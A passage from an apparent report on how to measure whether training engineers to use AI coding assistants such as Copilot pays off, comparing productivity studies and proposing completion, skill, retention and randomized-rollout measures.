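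| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early 2026 | Pull requests | 24% more | 15% to 34% more |

Better tools explain part of the difference, especially between METR's two trials, but they don't explain why the simple Copilot of 2022 did better than the tools of early 2025. Differences between the developers help explain that. METR chose developers who knew their code extremely well, and they slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. At Microsoft, the only one of the three companies whose data included hire dates and job levels, newer and more junior developers seemed to gain more from Copilot.

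The measures differ too. METR fixed each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI, so nobody could look faster by making the tasks smaller. But an engineer who splits one large pull request into two small ones doubles her pull request count without doing more work.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on programming with AI, cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The data don't come from a trial, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. They suggest that Microsoft's courses should spend at least as long on reviewing code as on generating it.

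### How to tell whether a trained engineer has gained anything

Completion is the easiest outcome to measure. Completion rates for free online courses on large open platforms such as edX have usually been around one in ten or lower. These rates overstate the problem, because signing up costs nothing and some people want only one lesson. Employees whose manager gives them time for a course should finish far more often, but at Gap, more than a third of the standard group handed in no document for the last exercise of a training day their own employer organised.

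Finishing a course doesn't prove that someone learned much, and the course's own quizzes aren't enough to show it. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), people on a robotics training programme, some of them from the US Navy, did significantly better on quizzes after each unit of an AI course, but their scores on a separate test of AI literacy didn't significantly improve. One of the two groups had only 13 trainees, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Trainees may also have remembered the quiz answers without being able to use them elsewhere.

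Results also depend on whether people may use AI in the test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also describes a trial in which 69 children and teenagers learned Python, some of them with an AI coding assistant. Those with the assistant did far better during the lessons, but scored about the same as the others in a test without it straight afterwards. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people, but that a gap remained in a later exercise without AI.

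Engineers will have AI at work, so a test that bans it would miss much of what the course is for. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) counts checking AI's output as a skill alongside writing precise prompts. A practical test could cover both using AI and noticing when it is wrong. An engineer might have an hour to add a feature with Copilot, then half an hour to review a different change in which the examiners have hidden five bugs. Her scores before and after the course would be a better measure of her ability than a multiple-choice exam.

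Six months after a course, an engineer may have forgotten most of it or gone back to old habits. Microsoft could check this by adapting a measure from a study of its own engineers, which counted someone as a continuing user if they used Copilot CLI on at least five of the first 14 days. It could apply a similar rule in the sixth month after a course, if employers agreed to share the data. In the study, engineers who had already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it, presumably because they could return to a familiar one. For them, a low rate of continued use wouldn't mean that the training had failed.

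Engineers can use AI tools without benefiting from them, as METR's developers did in 2025. The hardest and most important question is whether trained engineers produce or earn more than similar engineers without the training. Pay alone would be a slow and unreliable measure. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports that the economists Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in Denmark and found that AI chatbots had brought modest productivity gains and almost no increase in pay. Iwatsuki's interviews at the Japanese company J suggested the same about pay. Output changes sooner, but anyone counting pull requests would also have to measure quality, for example by tracking how many bugs customers later find.

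Either measure needs a comparison group. If trained engineers produce 20% more in 2028 than in 2026, better AI models might account for the whole increase. Studying volunteers can also distort the results, because people who sign up for a course are often those who would have taught themselves.

Microsoft could solve both problems cheaply by choosing at random who is trained first, since it can't teach a million people at once. If 800 engineers at NEC applied for a workshop with 400 places, half could attend in the spring and the rest in the autumn. Microsoft could compare the two groups after six months, before the second is trained, and nobody would lose the chance to attend. Groups of 400 would be large enough to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of engineers who regularly use Copilot. Output varies so much that the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the manufacturer couldn't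 measure the gain precisely with almost 5,000 developers. A test of output would therefore need many more people, but a million trainees would be enough.
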